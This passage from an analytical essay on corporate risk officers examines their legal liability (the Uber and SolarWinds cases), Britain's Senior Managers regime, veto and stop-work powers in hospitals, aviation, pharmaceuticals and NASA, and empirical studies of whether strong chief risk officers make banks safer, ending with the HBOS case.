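The rules address these methods in rather general terms. The FCA wants the CRO to have "sufficient" resources and unfettered access to any part of the business that could affect the firm's risks. The rules are more specific in Bahrain, where the CRO must take part in key decisions, such as those on strategy and new products, and a board committee approves the CRO's budget. A DPO could try to argue that a budget cut is a "disadvantage" under Article 38(3), but would have to link the cut to the DPO's own work, which is difficult when every department's budget was cut that year.

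Directors can find out more easily by asking the officer in a private session how many reviews the department skipped for lack of staff and which meetings the officer no longer attends.

### Uber

Risk officers have more reason to speak up when they are protected for doing so and personally liable for staying silent. Two American security chiefs have become the standard examples of this liability.

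Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the FTC was investigating how the company had lost drivers' data in 2014. He testified to the FTC about Uber's encryption and supervised at least two of the company's official statements. According to the Ninth Circuit's decision on his appeal, *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), hackers got in again by a similar method in October 2016 and downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of some 600,000 people.

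Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and some of his colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws. Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He told other employees that he had informed the general counsel, but he had not. Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive in 2017, and Sullivan assured him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

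A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowing about a felony and concealing it. In 2023 a judge gave him three years' probation, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for 29 June.

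Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to decide whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a conviction requires such a duty. Uber admittedly had a duty to disclose, and the court concluded that any jury that found Sullivan had withheld the information to obstruct the FTC would also have found that he had caused Uber to break its duty. An officer can therefore commit a crime by getting the company to keep quiet, even if no law requires the officer to report.

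Telling his superior did not protect Sullivan either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ* reports that Uber avoided prosecution over the breach by agreeing to help prosecute him. Even when a chief executive suggests handling a problem quietly, the company may later have good reasons to help prosecutors against the risk officer.

### SolarWinds

The second case ended without resolving the question. In October 2023 the SEC sued the Texas software company SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, over a breach that had affected hundreds of public companies and several federal agencies. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*, the SEC alleged that the company had played down its security risks to investors before the breach and that Brown had minimised the hack. The SEC had never before sued a security executive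 in a case like this.

A judge threw out part of the complaint (Alston & Bird, 2025). McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) reports that the parties told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle. On 20 November, the SEC dropped the whole case for good. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said only that it acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. After two years of litigation, CISOs knew little more about when the SEC might sue them over what their company tells investors.

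### Does liability make officers speak?

The argument for liability starts from the officer's incentives. In an invented example, an officer who reports a problem has a 30% chance of losing the job, at a cost of one year's salary, while an officer who hides it faces a penalty of two years' salary if the authorities find out. Reporting therefore costs 0.3 of a year's salary on average, so an officer who cares only about money will stay silent unless the chance of punishment is above 15%. If requiring a board vote to remove the officer reduces the chance of losing the job to 10%, the chance of punishment needs to be above only 5%. Liability therefore works better when the officer is also well protected, and a penalty that the authorities hardly ever impose will do little to make an officer report problems if the chief executive can fire that officer at will.

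Liability also helps an officer resist an insistent superior, because saying "I could go to prison for this" ends an argument more quickly than appealing to good practice.

The objection is that officers often carry blame for decisions that other people made. A CISO who was refused money to replace an old system may be the first person investigators want to question after a break-in. Capable people can avoid this by taking a different job. Those who stay may protect themselves by reporting more or writing less, depending on what the law punishes. If it punishes silence, as Britain's money-laundering offence does, officers will report doubtful cases to be safe. They will write fewer candid internal documents if those can be used as evidence against them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared CISOs would stop documenting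 weaknesses for this reason.

That fear is plausible, but it is a prediction about what CISOs would do, and it came from an industry with an interest in how the case ended. The Sullivan case gives it limited support, because the jury convicted him for concealing a breach from investigators, which an honest officer can avoid doing. The allegations against Brown were more worrying for the profession because they concerned how a company describes its own security. Honest people can disagree about that description, and other managers help to decide it. A rule that punishes deception but leaves employers to deal with poor judgement would keep most of the incentive to speak and deter fewer good candidates.

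### The British middle course

Britain spreads liability across a firm's senior management. Its Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016, later added insurers, and expanded in December 2019 to about 48,000 other financial firms. Regulators approve people before they take senior posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map of who is responsible for what.

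The CRO is one of these senior managers, but so are the chief executive and other top executives. If a lending business fails, the regulator can ask the executive responsible for lending what he did, and ask the CRO why nobody stopped him. The arrangement may also make executives more willing to listen to the CRO, since an executive who is personally accountable for a business has a reason to want early warnings about it. Regulators can also use it against a chief executive who goes after an internal critic. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley of Barclays for trying to unmask a whistleblower.

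The PRA evaluated the regime in 2020 and was pleased with it. Around 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. But Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the PRA surveyed 120 firms, less than 10% of the 1,500 or so it regulates. These firms were also giving their regulator an opinion of its own rules. Everyone Reid interviewed insisted on anonymity because the subject was sensitive, which suggests that firms may not have been entirely frank with the PRA.

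Punishment has been rare. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that between March 2016 and September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. The consultancy that obtained the figures compared them with the almost 50,000 firms under the regime and questioned whether it was effective. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of those firms had been covered for less than a year. Simmons & Simmons add that over a similar period the PRA, which had approved about 7,850 senior managers, received 16 notifications of misconduct by them, or roughly one for every 490 managers. These numbers could mean either that the threat of punishment keeps managers honest or that firms seldom report them.

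There is slightly more evidence on recruitment. Jones, reporting on the evaluation for Reuters, mentions that managers were nervous when the regime began, and DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* lists a lack of diversity in recruitment among the unintended consequences the PRA found. Perhaps firms preferred candidates who resembled people the regulator had already approved. These reports are some evidence that personal accountability affects who gets senior jobs, but they are far from proof that the best candidates stayed away.

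Since then, complaints have mostly been about paperwork. Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SMCR to streamline senior manager accountability* (2026) reports that the industry considers the regime broadly effective but finds approvals and administration too burdensome. In April 2026 the regulators simplified several requirements, including those on statements of responsibilities. Birketts' *What the reforms to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime mean* explains that the Treasury also wants to let regulators decide which posts need their approval in advance, and that the number of senior manager roles may fall. If the CRO's post no longer needed advance approval, a chief executive could replace a troublesome CRO without a regulator first approving the successor.

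## Can a risk officer stop a decision?

Protecting a risk officer's pay and job makes it safer for them to give a warning, but doesn't require anyone to act on it. Risk officers' powers range from giving an opinion to stopping work that has already started.

| Power | What the officer can do | What the manager can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Give an opinion | Ignore it |
| Challenge on the record | Have the objection written down | Go ahead, and perhaps have to explain later |
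| Force a decision upward | Send the dispute to someone more senior | Argue the case there |
| Co-approve | Withhold a signature that the decision needs | Fix the problem or appeal |
| Veto | Block a decision that managers could otherwise take alone | Fix the problem or appeal |
| Stop work | Halt something already under way | Appeal while the work stands still |

A data protection officer mostly has the first power. A lawyer who takes a suspected fraud past the chief legal officer to the directors uses the third.

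Co-approval and a veto both let a risk officer stop a decision, but they differ when the officer does nothing. A decision that needs the officer's signature waits until the officer signs, so an overworked or timid officer holds it up. If the officer has only a veto, the decision goes ahead unless the officer objects. A firm should therefore require a signature if it fears that a hesitant officer would let risky decisions through, though it will prefer a veto if it is more worried about delay.

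### The radiation safety officer

American hospitals need a licence to use radioactive material on patients, and their management must appoint a radiation safety officer. The officer agrees in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection programme, according to LegalFix's copy of the rule, *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the hospital to give this officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify problems, start or recommend corrections, stop unsafe operations and check that people have made the corrections. Time and resources matter as much as authority, because an officer without time for inspections will seldom know when to stop an operation.

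Suppose the officer finds contamination in the room where staff prepare radioactive doses. She closes the room for the afternoon, the staff clean it, and she tests it again before they go back in. If she was wrong, some patients have waited a day unnecessarily. The paragraph that gives her the power to stop unsafe work does not define "unsafe", so she must use her own judgement, but the stop is short and she can lift it herself.

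Companies that use radiation to look for flaws in metal have a similar officer. FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography* lists one of the officer's duties as taking control of corrective action, "including stopping of operations when necessary".

### The airline dispatcher

An aircraft dispatcher plans flights from the ground and follows them after departure. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), a rule for American domestic airline flights, makes the dispatcher and the captain jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. They may sign the release "only if they both believe" the flight is safe, according to *Responsibility for dispatch release* in eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. The dispatcher can let somebody else sign for a particular flight but cannot delegate the authority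 to dispatch, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule.

The dispatcher and the pilot share co-approval, so both must approve the flight before it leaves. After departure, the dispatcher also has something close to a power to stop work, and must cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned.

The captain will be on board and can see the aircraft, while the dispatcher can make calls from a desk without passengers to look after. But if both rely on the same faulty weather report, the second signature adds very little. Requiring both signatures also means that one overcautious person can ground a safe flight.

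Joint responsibility does not prevent commercial pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, advised the regulator, the FAA, to tell airlines to "refrain from suggesting continued flight in the interest of airline scheduling", and an FAA circular repeats the recommendation. The board probably would not have given this advice if it had thought the rules on signatures were enough.

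### The qualified person

In the European Union, a drug company cannot sell a batch of medicine until a "qualified person" has certified it. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the qualified person certifies that the batch complies with good manufacturing practice (a published set of standards) and with the product's marketing authorisation (the licence that specifies how the company makes and tests it). Until then, the batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The company also needs safeguards, such as separate and labelled storage, to keep uncertified medicine out of saleable stock.

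The annex lists 21 points that the qualified person must secure but may delegate, since no individual could check them all alone. They include the source of the raw materials, the test results and any complaints still open. The qualified person must personally ensure that the certification is recorded in a register, and inspectors must be able to consult that record for at least five years.

The qualified person has some room for judgement. If something unexpected happens during manufacture, they may still certify the batch, provided that the ingredients and the finished medicine meet their registered specifications. The company must investigate the deviation thoroughly, and the qualified person needs a documented assessment that its effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible.

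### NASA after Columbia

A power to stop work can exist for years without anybody using it. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, after a piece of foam had struck it during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA said in its first briefings that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the investigators found otherwise. Safety staff on the teams that dealt with the foam strike were largely silent. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, which might have proved that the shuttle was in danger. Programme managers refused, and the engineers then had to prove the danger without the pictures.

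The shuttle programme also controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them. NASA tracked 4,222 hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them, or 77%, had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. NASA's safety office, created after the Challenger accident, set policy but did not run the safety work, and most of the staff who did that work depended on the shuttle programme for funding.

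In 2002 a task force had proposed that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent group should be able to halt launch preparations. More broadly, it mainly recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Warwick, explained, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

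The board had some evidence that this kind of independence works. The Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, independently checks US Air Force rockets and certifies in a letter that each one is ready to launch. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector, and the board credited the checks with significantly reducing engineering errors. But military and commercial launches may differ in their rockets, budgets and tolerance for delay, so the checks may explain only part of the gap.

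NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual experts through "technical warrants". One of them held the warrant for the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carries the crew. Headquarters paid for the experts' work from a common pool. According to SpaceRef, a task group that reviewed NASA's preparations for flying again thought this arrangement met the board's intent because it took technical requirements out of the shuttle programme's direct control.

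The warrants did not last long. In 2006 a new Administrator, Michael Griffin, began to move the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. In March 2007 NASA issued a new management directive for all its space flight programmes (NASA, 2007). NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, written for staff at the time, describe three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. Their power comes from the Administrator, and their funding does not come from the projects they check.

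Suppose NASA requires a fuel tank to withstand twice the expected pressure, and a project chooses to build one that withstands two and a half times. The project can drop the extra half without asking anyone outside the project. If it wants to go below twice the expected pressure, it needs a waiver from the technical authority, whose ruling is binding. The project can accept the ruling, withdraw the request or appeal.

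NASA's technical authorities co-approve waivers, but they have less power in other disputes. They sit on the project's decision-making boards and can lodge a formal dissent, which goes up the hierarchy level by level, if necessary to the Administrator. Meanwhile, the project manager may usually "proceed at risk" after informing the next level up.

The arrangement has lasted. NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) records that a review left its structure and scope unchanged, and NASA (2023) was still clarifying the details in its governance handbook. This suggests that programme managers can accept the arrangement, but it is little evidence that the technical authorities stop the right decisions.

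### When the officer owns the decision

The main objection to letting risk officers approve decisions is that they may later have to criticise those decisions. A chief risk officer on a loan committee, for example, may have to criticise loans he helped approve.

The European Central Bank found that at some banks the CRO chaired the committee that approves loans, and it asked whether the rules allowed this. In the arrangement it described, the committee decided by majority, so the CRO could presumably be outvoted by the other regular members, who were the head of the relevant customer team and a representative of the business that brought in the loan. The CRO was personally liable for the decisions and could not escalate them to the chief executive.

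In an answer published in April 2022, *Chief Risk Officer (CRO) Chairman Credit Risk Committee*, the European Banking Authority said that having the CRO chair a bank's credit committee is "not compliant" with EU rules. A credit committee belongs to the first line, so a CRO who chairs it takes on the decisions that the CRO is supposed to monitor. The CRO may still take part in the committee and challenge, object to or veto a loan, but may not approve one. The veto can apply only below the bank's highest level of decision, and the bank must specify the veto's scope, how to appeal against it and how the management body becomes involved. Responsibility for the loans stays with the business and ultimately with the management body.

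The distinction between vetoing and approving is sensible, but a decision not to veto can begin to look like consent. Suppose the committee considers 400 loans in a year and the CRO vetoes four. If one of the other 396 goes bad, somebody will ask why he let it through, even though he didn't formally approve it, and he may be tempted to call it bad luck.

The objection is weaker against the qualified person and the dispatcher, who decide whether a batch or a flight meets a standard and don't need to ask whether it will make money. A credit committee has to weigh profit against risk in every loan, so a CRO who votes on the committee is doing the bankers' job. Even so, a qualified person who has certified a batch has a motive to play down a later complaint about it.

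One remedy is to have someone else review the risk officer's decisions. NASA applies the principle that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". Some of its engineering authorities also manage systems engineering for the project they oversee. When one of them wants to change or waive a requirement set at their own level, a second engineering authority, who has no project job, must agree. At a bank, internal audit could review the loans that the chief risk officer chose not to veto.

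### What makes a veto workable

A veto needs a clear criterion, so that an officer who uses it can point to a standard instead of defending a personal opinion. The qualified person has the most complete criterion, set out in the marketing authorisation and the manufacturing rules. But a written standard covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. That is a good reason to let a radiation safety officer stop anything "unsafe", even if this leads to some disputes about what the word means.

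The officer can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the stop is easy to reverse and the appeal is quick. In a hypothetical case, halting a production line costs $50,000 a day and would prevent an accident costing $10 million. A one-day halt is worth its cost if the chance of the accident is above 0.5%. If the line stays halted during a 30-day appeal, the halt costs $1.5 million, and the chance has to be above 15%.

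Most worthwhile halts will look like mistakes afterwards. If the chance of an accident is 1%, the officer is right to stop the line for a day, even though 99 times out of 100 nothing would have happened. An employer who counts those 99 days against the officer will soon have an officer who waits for proof of danger before stopping work.

Whether the decision-maker may go ahead during an appeal should depend on whether a mistake could be corrected later. A NASA project that proceeds at risk with a disputed design can redo the design later at some expense, but it cannot redo a launch. NASA advises settling a dissent before acting "whenever possible", which leaves the project manager to judge when that is.

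The appeal should go to somebody who did not propose the decision. If the head of lending can overrule the CRO's veto on the head of lending's own deal, the CRO can only advise. A chief executive who overrules the CRO should sign a short note giving the reasons, and the directors should see it so that they can compare it with what happens next. If the chief executive has overruled ten vetoes and none of the decisions caused harm, the criterion may be too strict. If the CRO has vetoed nothing in three years, the directors should ask the CRO why in a private session.

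## Do firms with stronger risk officers fare better?

Most statistical studies of whether a powerful risk officer makes a firm safer concern American banks. Listed banks describe their senior managers in public filings, their daily share prices reflect how investors judge them, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis put them all under strain at once. The studies disagree, partly because each measures something different about the officer.

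### Reporting to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested the effect of the reporting line. They collected data on how 372 US banks organised their boards and risk management in 2006, then tracked the banks' shares from July 2007 to December 2008. The shares fell 38% on average over those 18 months. Smaller banks did not disclose enough about their chief risk officers to show a reporting line, so the reporting-line analysis covers 85 larger banks, whose shares fell 26% on average.

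After adjusting for size, capital, lending and other features, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had stock returns about 24 percentage points higher than banks with neither reporting line. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower than banks with neither. The difference between the two groups was about $52 on a share that cost $100 in July 2007. Return on equity, the profit a bank makes on its shareholders' money, showed the same pattern.

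These very large effects come from very few banks: only seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. If two or three of the seven had avoided bad mortgages for some unrelated reason, much of the gap could disappear. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured feature of the banks might explain the result, and that they had no valid statistical method for ruling this out. The study does not test the dual reporting line that American rules now require, because it compares CROs who reported to the board with those who reported to the chief executive.

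Their other findings make it harder to believe that stronger risk officers improved returns. A CRO's place in the top management team made no detectable difference to returns. Having a risk committee was associated with returns 31 percentage points lower, while each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On those figures, a bank with a committee had higher returns than one without only if the committee met at least seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times. It is hard to see how a committee that rarely meets, even if it is useless, could cost shareholders almost a third of their money. More probably, some of the banks that set up committees were already heading for trouble.

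Banks whose boards had more independent directors, or more directors from finance, also tended to have worse returns, although the link was often too weak to distinguish from chance. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis these boards pushed their banks to take risks that shareholders liked at the time. If so, a CRO with a direct line to the board may find that the directors want more risk than the chief executive does.

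### Pay and rank

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more data. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies that held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007, and scored each one for every year from 1994 to 2009 in which it existed. The score combines six facts:

- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent;
- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
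- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the committee that oversaw risk had experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

The index measures how highly the bank ranked and paid its CRO and how active and experienced its directors were, but not whom the CRO reported to.

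Ellul and Yerramilli's main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) had about 5% lower tail risk the following year, so its shares fell by roughly 4.4% on those days. When they compared each bank only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13%, which would bring the fall to about 4.1%. The second comparison is more convincing because it removes the effect of anything about a bank that never changes, such as a long tradition of caution.

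Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during the crisis. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a return on assets 89% above the crisis average, though Ellul and Yerramilli say this figure should be treated very cautiously.

The study is less clear about what the high-scoring banks did differently. The 2012 version no longer supports the most obvious explanation, that a strong CRO kept the bank away from the mortgage securities that set off the crisis. According to Aebi and colleagues' summary, an earlier draft linked high scores to smaller holdings of these securities and less derivatives trading. In the 2012 version, neither link is statistically significant once the calculation allows for the very largest banks holding disproportionately large amounts. High-scoring banks may have avoided losses in some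 other way.

It is also unclear how much the CRO contributed to these results. Ellul and Yerramilli split the index into the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the directors' oversight. Higher profits in the crisis were linked mainly to the CRO's pay, while lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were linked mainly to the directors' oversight. When they compared each bank with itself over the full period, neither part alone had a significant link to tail risk. The pay figures are also rough. American companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli estimated the pay of a CRO outside that group as just below that of the fifth. If a bank had no CRO, they used the finance chief's pay where it was available.

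Ellul and Yerramilli compare their results with a 2009 study of subprime lenders by Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig. They summarise it as finding that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of the top five executives' pay had fewer defaults on the mortgages they made. Defaults are a good outcome to study because they are much closer to a risk manager's daily work than share prices. But Ellul and Yerramilli elsewhere describe the same measure as capturing the finance chief's power. If that description is right, the study provides little evidence about risk officers. Even if it is wrong, lenders that pay their risk managers well may have fewer defaults simply because they are more cautious.

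### A CRO who brings in more risk

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) reached a less favorable conclusion in *The Hazards of Expert Control*. They studied 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and linked the appointment of a CRO to greater use of new, complex derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. According to a University of Toronto summary, banks with CROs did not make more use of futures and forwards, which are older and simpler derivatives.

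They propose two mechanisms. The first is that CROs arrived with their own agenda of earning the most profit for each unit of risk. Pernell, quoted by the American Sociological Association, says that CROs "rebranded themselves" and came to see the bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. For example, a hypothetical bank's rules allow it to lose up to $100 million on a bad day, but it has always stayed below $70 million to be safe. A CRO with better models tells the directors that the bank can measure its risk precisely enough to go up to $95 million, which is still within the limit, and recommends using derivatives to do so. If actual losses are 10% higher than the models predict, the bank would lose $77 million under the old approach and about $105 million, more than its limit, under the new one.

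The second mechanism is "moral licensing", psychologists' term for people's tendency to behave worse after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues argue that this happens in organisations too, and that simply appointing a CRO led the managers of a bank's trading desks to police their own risks less. This resembles the criticism of the three lines model that each group assumes another is handling the risk.

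The first mechanism is plausible because the CRO's job was loosely defined. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of bank CROs, found that they interpreted their role as a "business partner" in different ways. Some wanted to be an expert voice in major decisions and others wanted to build risk measures into how the bank judged performance, but neither group saw its task as simply keeping risk down.

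The timing of appointments is a problem for this study too. A bank that plans to trade complex derivatives has good reason to hire someone who understands them, so it may have appointed a CRO because of the derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli did find higher scores at banks with larger derivatives businesses. Using more derivatives also doesn't necessarily mean losing more money, since banks buy some of them to protect themselves.

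Pernell and colleagues do not directly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli. They looked at whether a bank appointed a CRO, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also covers the officer's rank and pay and the directors' work. A bank could appoint a CRO, take more risk, and still be safer than a rival that appointed one and then ignored that officer.

### Careful firms choose strong officers

All these studies compare firms that chose their own arrangements, and a firm's reasons for choosing may affect its losses directly. In an invented case, 50 careful banks each have a 10% chance of a serious loss, and 50 aggressive banks each have a 30% chance. Risk officers make no difference at all. But 40 of the careful banks have a strong one, compared with only 10 of the aggressive banks. The loss rate among banks with strong officers is then

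(40 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.30) / 50 = 14%,

and among the others it is

(10 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.30) / 50 = 26%.

A researcher who could not see which banks were careful would conclude that a strong officer nearly halves the risk.

Selection can also make good officers look bad. Citicorp hired its first CISO because thieves had broken into its systems, so a comparison of banks in 1995 would have shown a CISO at the bank that had suffered the theft. Following a single firm over time can make officers look better than they are, because a firm that appoints one after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, whoever it appoints.

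Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this problem. Russia's 1998 financial crisis caused heavy losses at some American banks. If banks learned from such losses, the worst hit should have strengthened their risk management most. They did not, and their scores stayed below other banks' in the following years. This suggests that a fairly fixed attitude to risk shaped both the losses and the choice of officer, as in the invented case.

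Comparing each bank with itself over time accounts for attitudes that never change, but not for a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the CRO in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore tried to isolate the part of a bank's score that came from outside pressure. They predicted each bank's score from 2001 onwards using the average rise in scores between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. Higher predicted scores still went with lower tail risk.

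The method works only if changes at other banks were related to this bank's later risk solely through its own risk management. That is doubtful, because Congress let banks into new lines of business in 1999, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways, both by hiring risk managers and by changing what they traded. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain their whole result, which seems about right.

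### Banks that the law forced to appoint a CRO

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by studying a law that makes reluctant firms appoint an officer. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required listed American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well. (Congress and the regulators have since raised these thresholds.) *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used the act as a natural experiment on 94 banks between 2005 and 2015.

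The first test compared two groups of firms, all large enough for the law to cover. One group had to add a CRO or committee, and the other already had what the law required. If tail risk fell by two points in both groups after the change, the new officers would have contributed nothing, because the same fall happened without them. This comparison helps because both groups also faced the law's other rules, such as stress tests.

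The second test used the size thresholds. A bank with $49 billion in assets is much like one with $51 billion, but only the larger one had to have a CRO. Too few banks were that close to the threshold, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues included banks with between $20 billion and $80 billion.

The study found that neither the CRO nor the risk committee had a causal effect on risk, though the first test gave weak evidence that appointing a CRO slightly increased it. Risk fell strongly across the banks after the act, but the new posts do not seem to have been the reason. Banks also mentioned risk more often in their annual filings, where the word appeared an average of 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

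This design deals with selection better than the earlier studies do, but it addresses a narrower question. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted anyone with "risk" in their title as a CRO, and could not tell from the filings whether the officer reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee. They therefore tested little more than the title. The banks involved had also gone without a CRO until the law forced them to appoint one, and may have given the new officer as little power as they could.

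Banks had until January 2015 to appoint a CRO and the data stop that year, so the latest appointments had hardly any time to show an effect. The years before 2010 also included the crisis, while the years after were fairly calm for American banks. A CRO whose main value lies in preventing a disaster would look useless in calm years. If the crisis had hit one group of banks harder, that group's risk would also have fallen further afterwards as conditions returned to normal.

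In Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012), Robert Burns of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, said that having a risk committee and a chief risk officer did very little to convince him that a bank was overseeing its risks properly. Bert Otto of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another regulator, had asked his staff what distinguished the banks that came through the crisis well, and one answer was that they looked ahead and spotted problems early. That sounds right, though it is easy for examiners to see foresight in banks they already know survived.

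### Too few disasters to count

The events that matter most are rare, so even a very good officer's effect is hard to detect. Suppose a strong officer halves a firm's chance of a disaster from 1% a year to 0.5%. Over ten years, 100 firms with weak officers would have ten disasters on average, and 100 firms with strong ones would have five. Luck produces gaps of that size fairly often, and a standard statistical test would miss the effect about 75% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 470 firms in each group.

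Disasters do not always strike firms independently. In 2007 and 2008 the same fall in house prices hit all the banks at once. A study of 85 banks in one crisis shows which banks were well placed for that crisis, and the next one may have a different cause.

Researchers use share prices partly because they can observe thousands of them, but only a handful of disasters. But share prices also reflect what investors believe. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a high score went with better share returns only in the crisis years, and they suggest that frightened investors moved their money to banks with visibly strong risk management. In that case, some of the apparent benefit came from investors' faith in risk officers, whether or not the officers had prevented any losses. Profits and loan defaults depend less on investors' beliefs.

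### Why breach counts mislead

Chief information security officers (CISOs) are also hard to assess by the number of breaches a firm records, because that number includes only breaches somebody noticed, and a better CISO finds more of them. For example, a hypothetical firm might appoint a capable CISO who improves detection at once and prevention more slowly, so its recorded breaches could rise at first.

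| | Intrusions | Share that the firm detects | Breaches on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the appointment | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| First year | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Third year | 10 | 80% | 8 |

By the third year the CISO has halved the number of intrusions, yet the firm records a third more breaches than it did before the appointment. A study that stopped after the first year would find that the appointment had nearly tripled recorded breaches. Similarly, a data protection officer who makes it easier for customers to complain may receive more complaints even if the firm is treating their data better.

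Banks also have some discretion over when to admit that a loan has gone bad. In Ellul and Yerramilli's unadjusted comparison, banks with higher risk-management scores had more bad loans on their books. They read this as a sign that riskier banks invest more in risk management, but it could also mean that a strong CRO makes lenders admit their losses sooner.

Researchers can partly distinguish better detection from worse security by sorting breaches according to who found them. If a firm's own staff report more breaches while customers, police and outside researchers report fewer, detection has probably improved. If outsiders also find more, either security has got worse or attackers have become more active, and a comparison with similar firms in the same year would help show which. Hiring the same testers to attack a sample of firms would be better still, because the testers know how many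 times they got in.

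## How have firms with risk officers still failed?

Investigators have examined, at four financial firms, what happened between a risk officer's warning and the losses that followed. Comparisons of many firms cannot show this. Three of the four firms collapsed, and the fourth, Wells Fargo, survived a scandal. These cases probably make risk officers look wiser than they usually are, because parliaments do not summon officers to explain warnings about losses that never happened.

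### HBOS

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged, failed in October 2008. Paul Moore, a barrister and former partner at the accounting firm KPMG, was its head of regulatory risk in 2004; by his own account, he held the post from 2002 to 2005. He oversaw the bank's compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, and reported to the finance chief, Mike Ellis.

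*A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprints Moore's memorandum to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In it, Moore wrote that he had told the board the bank was growing too fast for its controls. After his department reviewed the sales culture, he advised the directors to consider how much sales could grow without putting customers and staff at risk. The company secretary left this advice out of the minutes. When Moore asked about the omission, Ellis replied that minutes were not a verbatim record and that he thought these were fine.

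On another occasion, the audit committee's papers did not include the full version of a critical report on the Halifax, although Moore had submitted it, so he circulated it himself. Ellis objected that the directors already had access to the material, and that sending it separately looked like "making an issue of it when we’re not". The committee's chair thanked Moore and said he now understood how serious the issues were. According to Moore, Ellis also reprimanded him for suggesting to the committee that someone in his job needed a direct line to a non-executive director.

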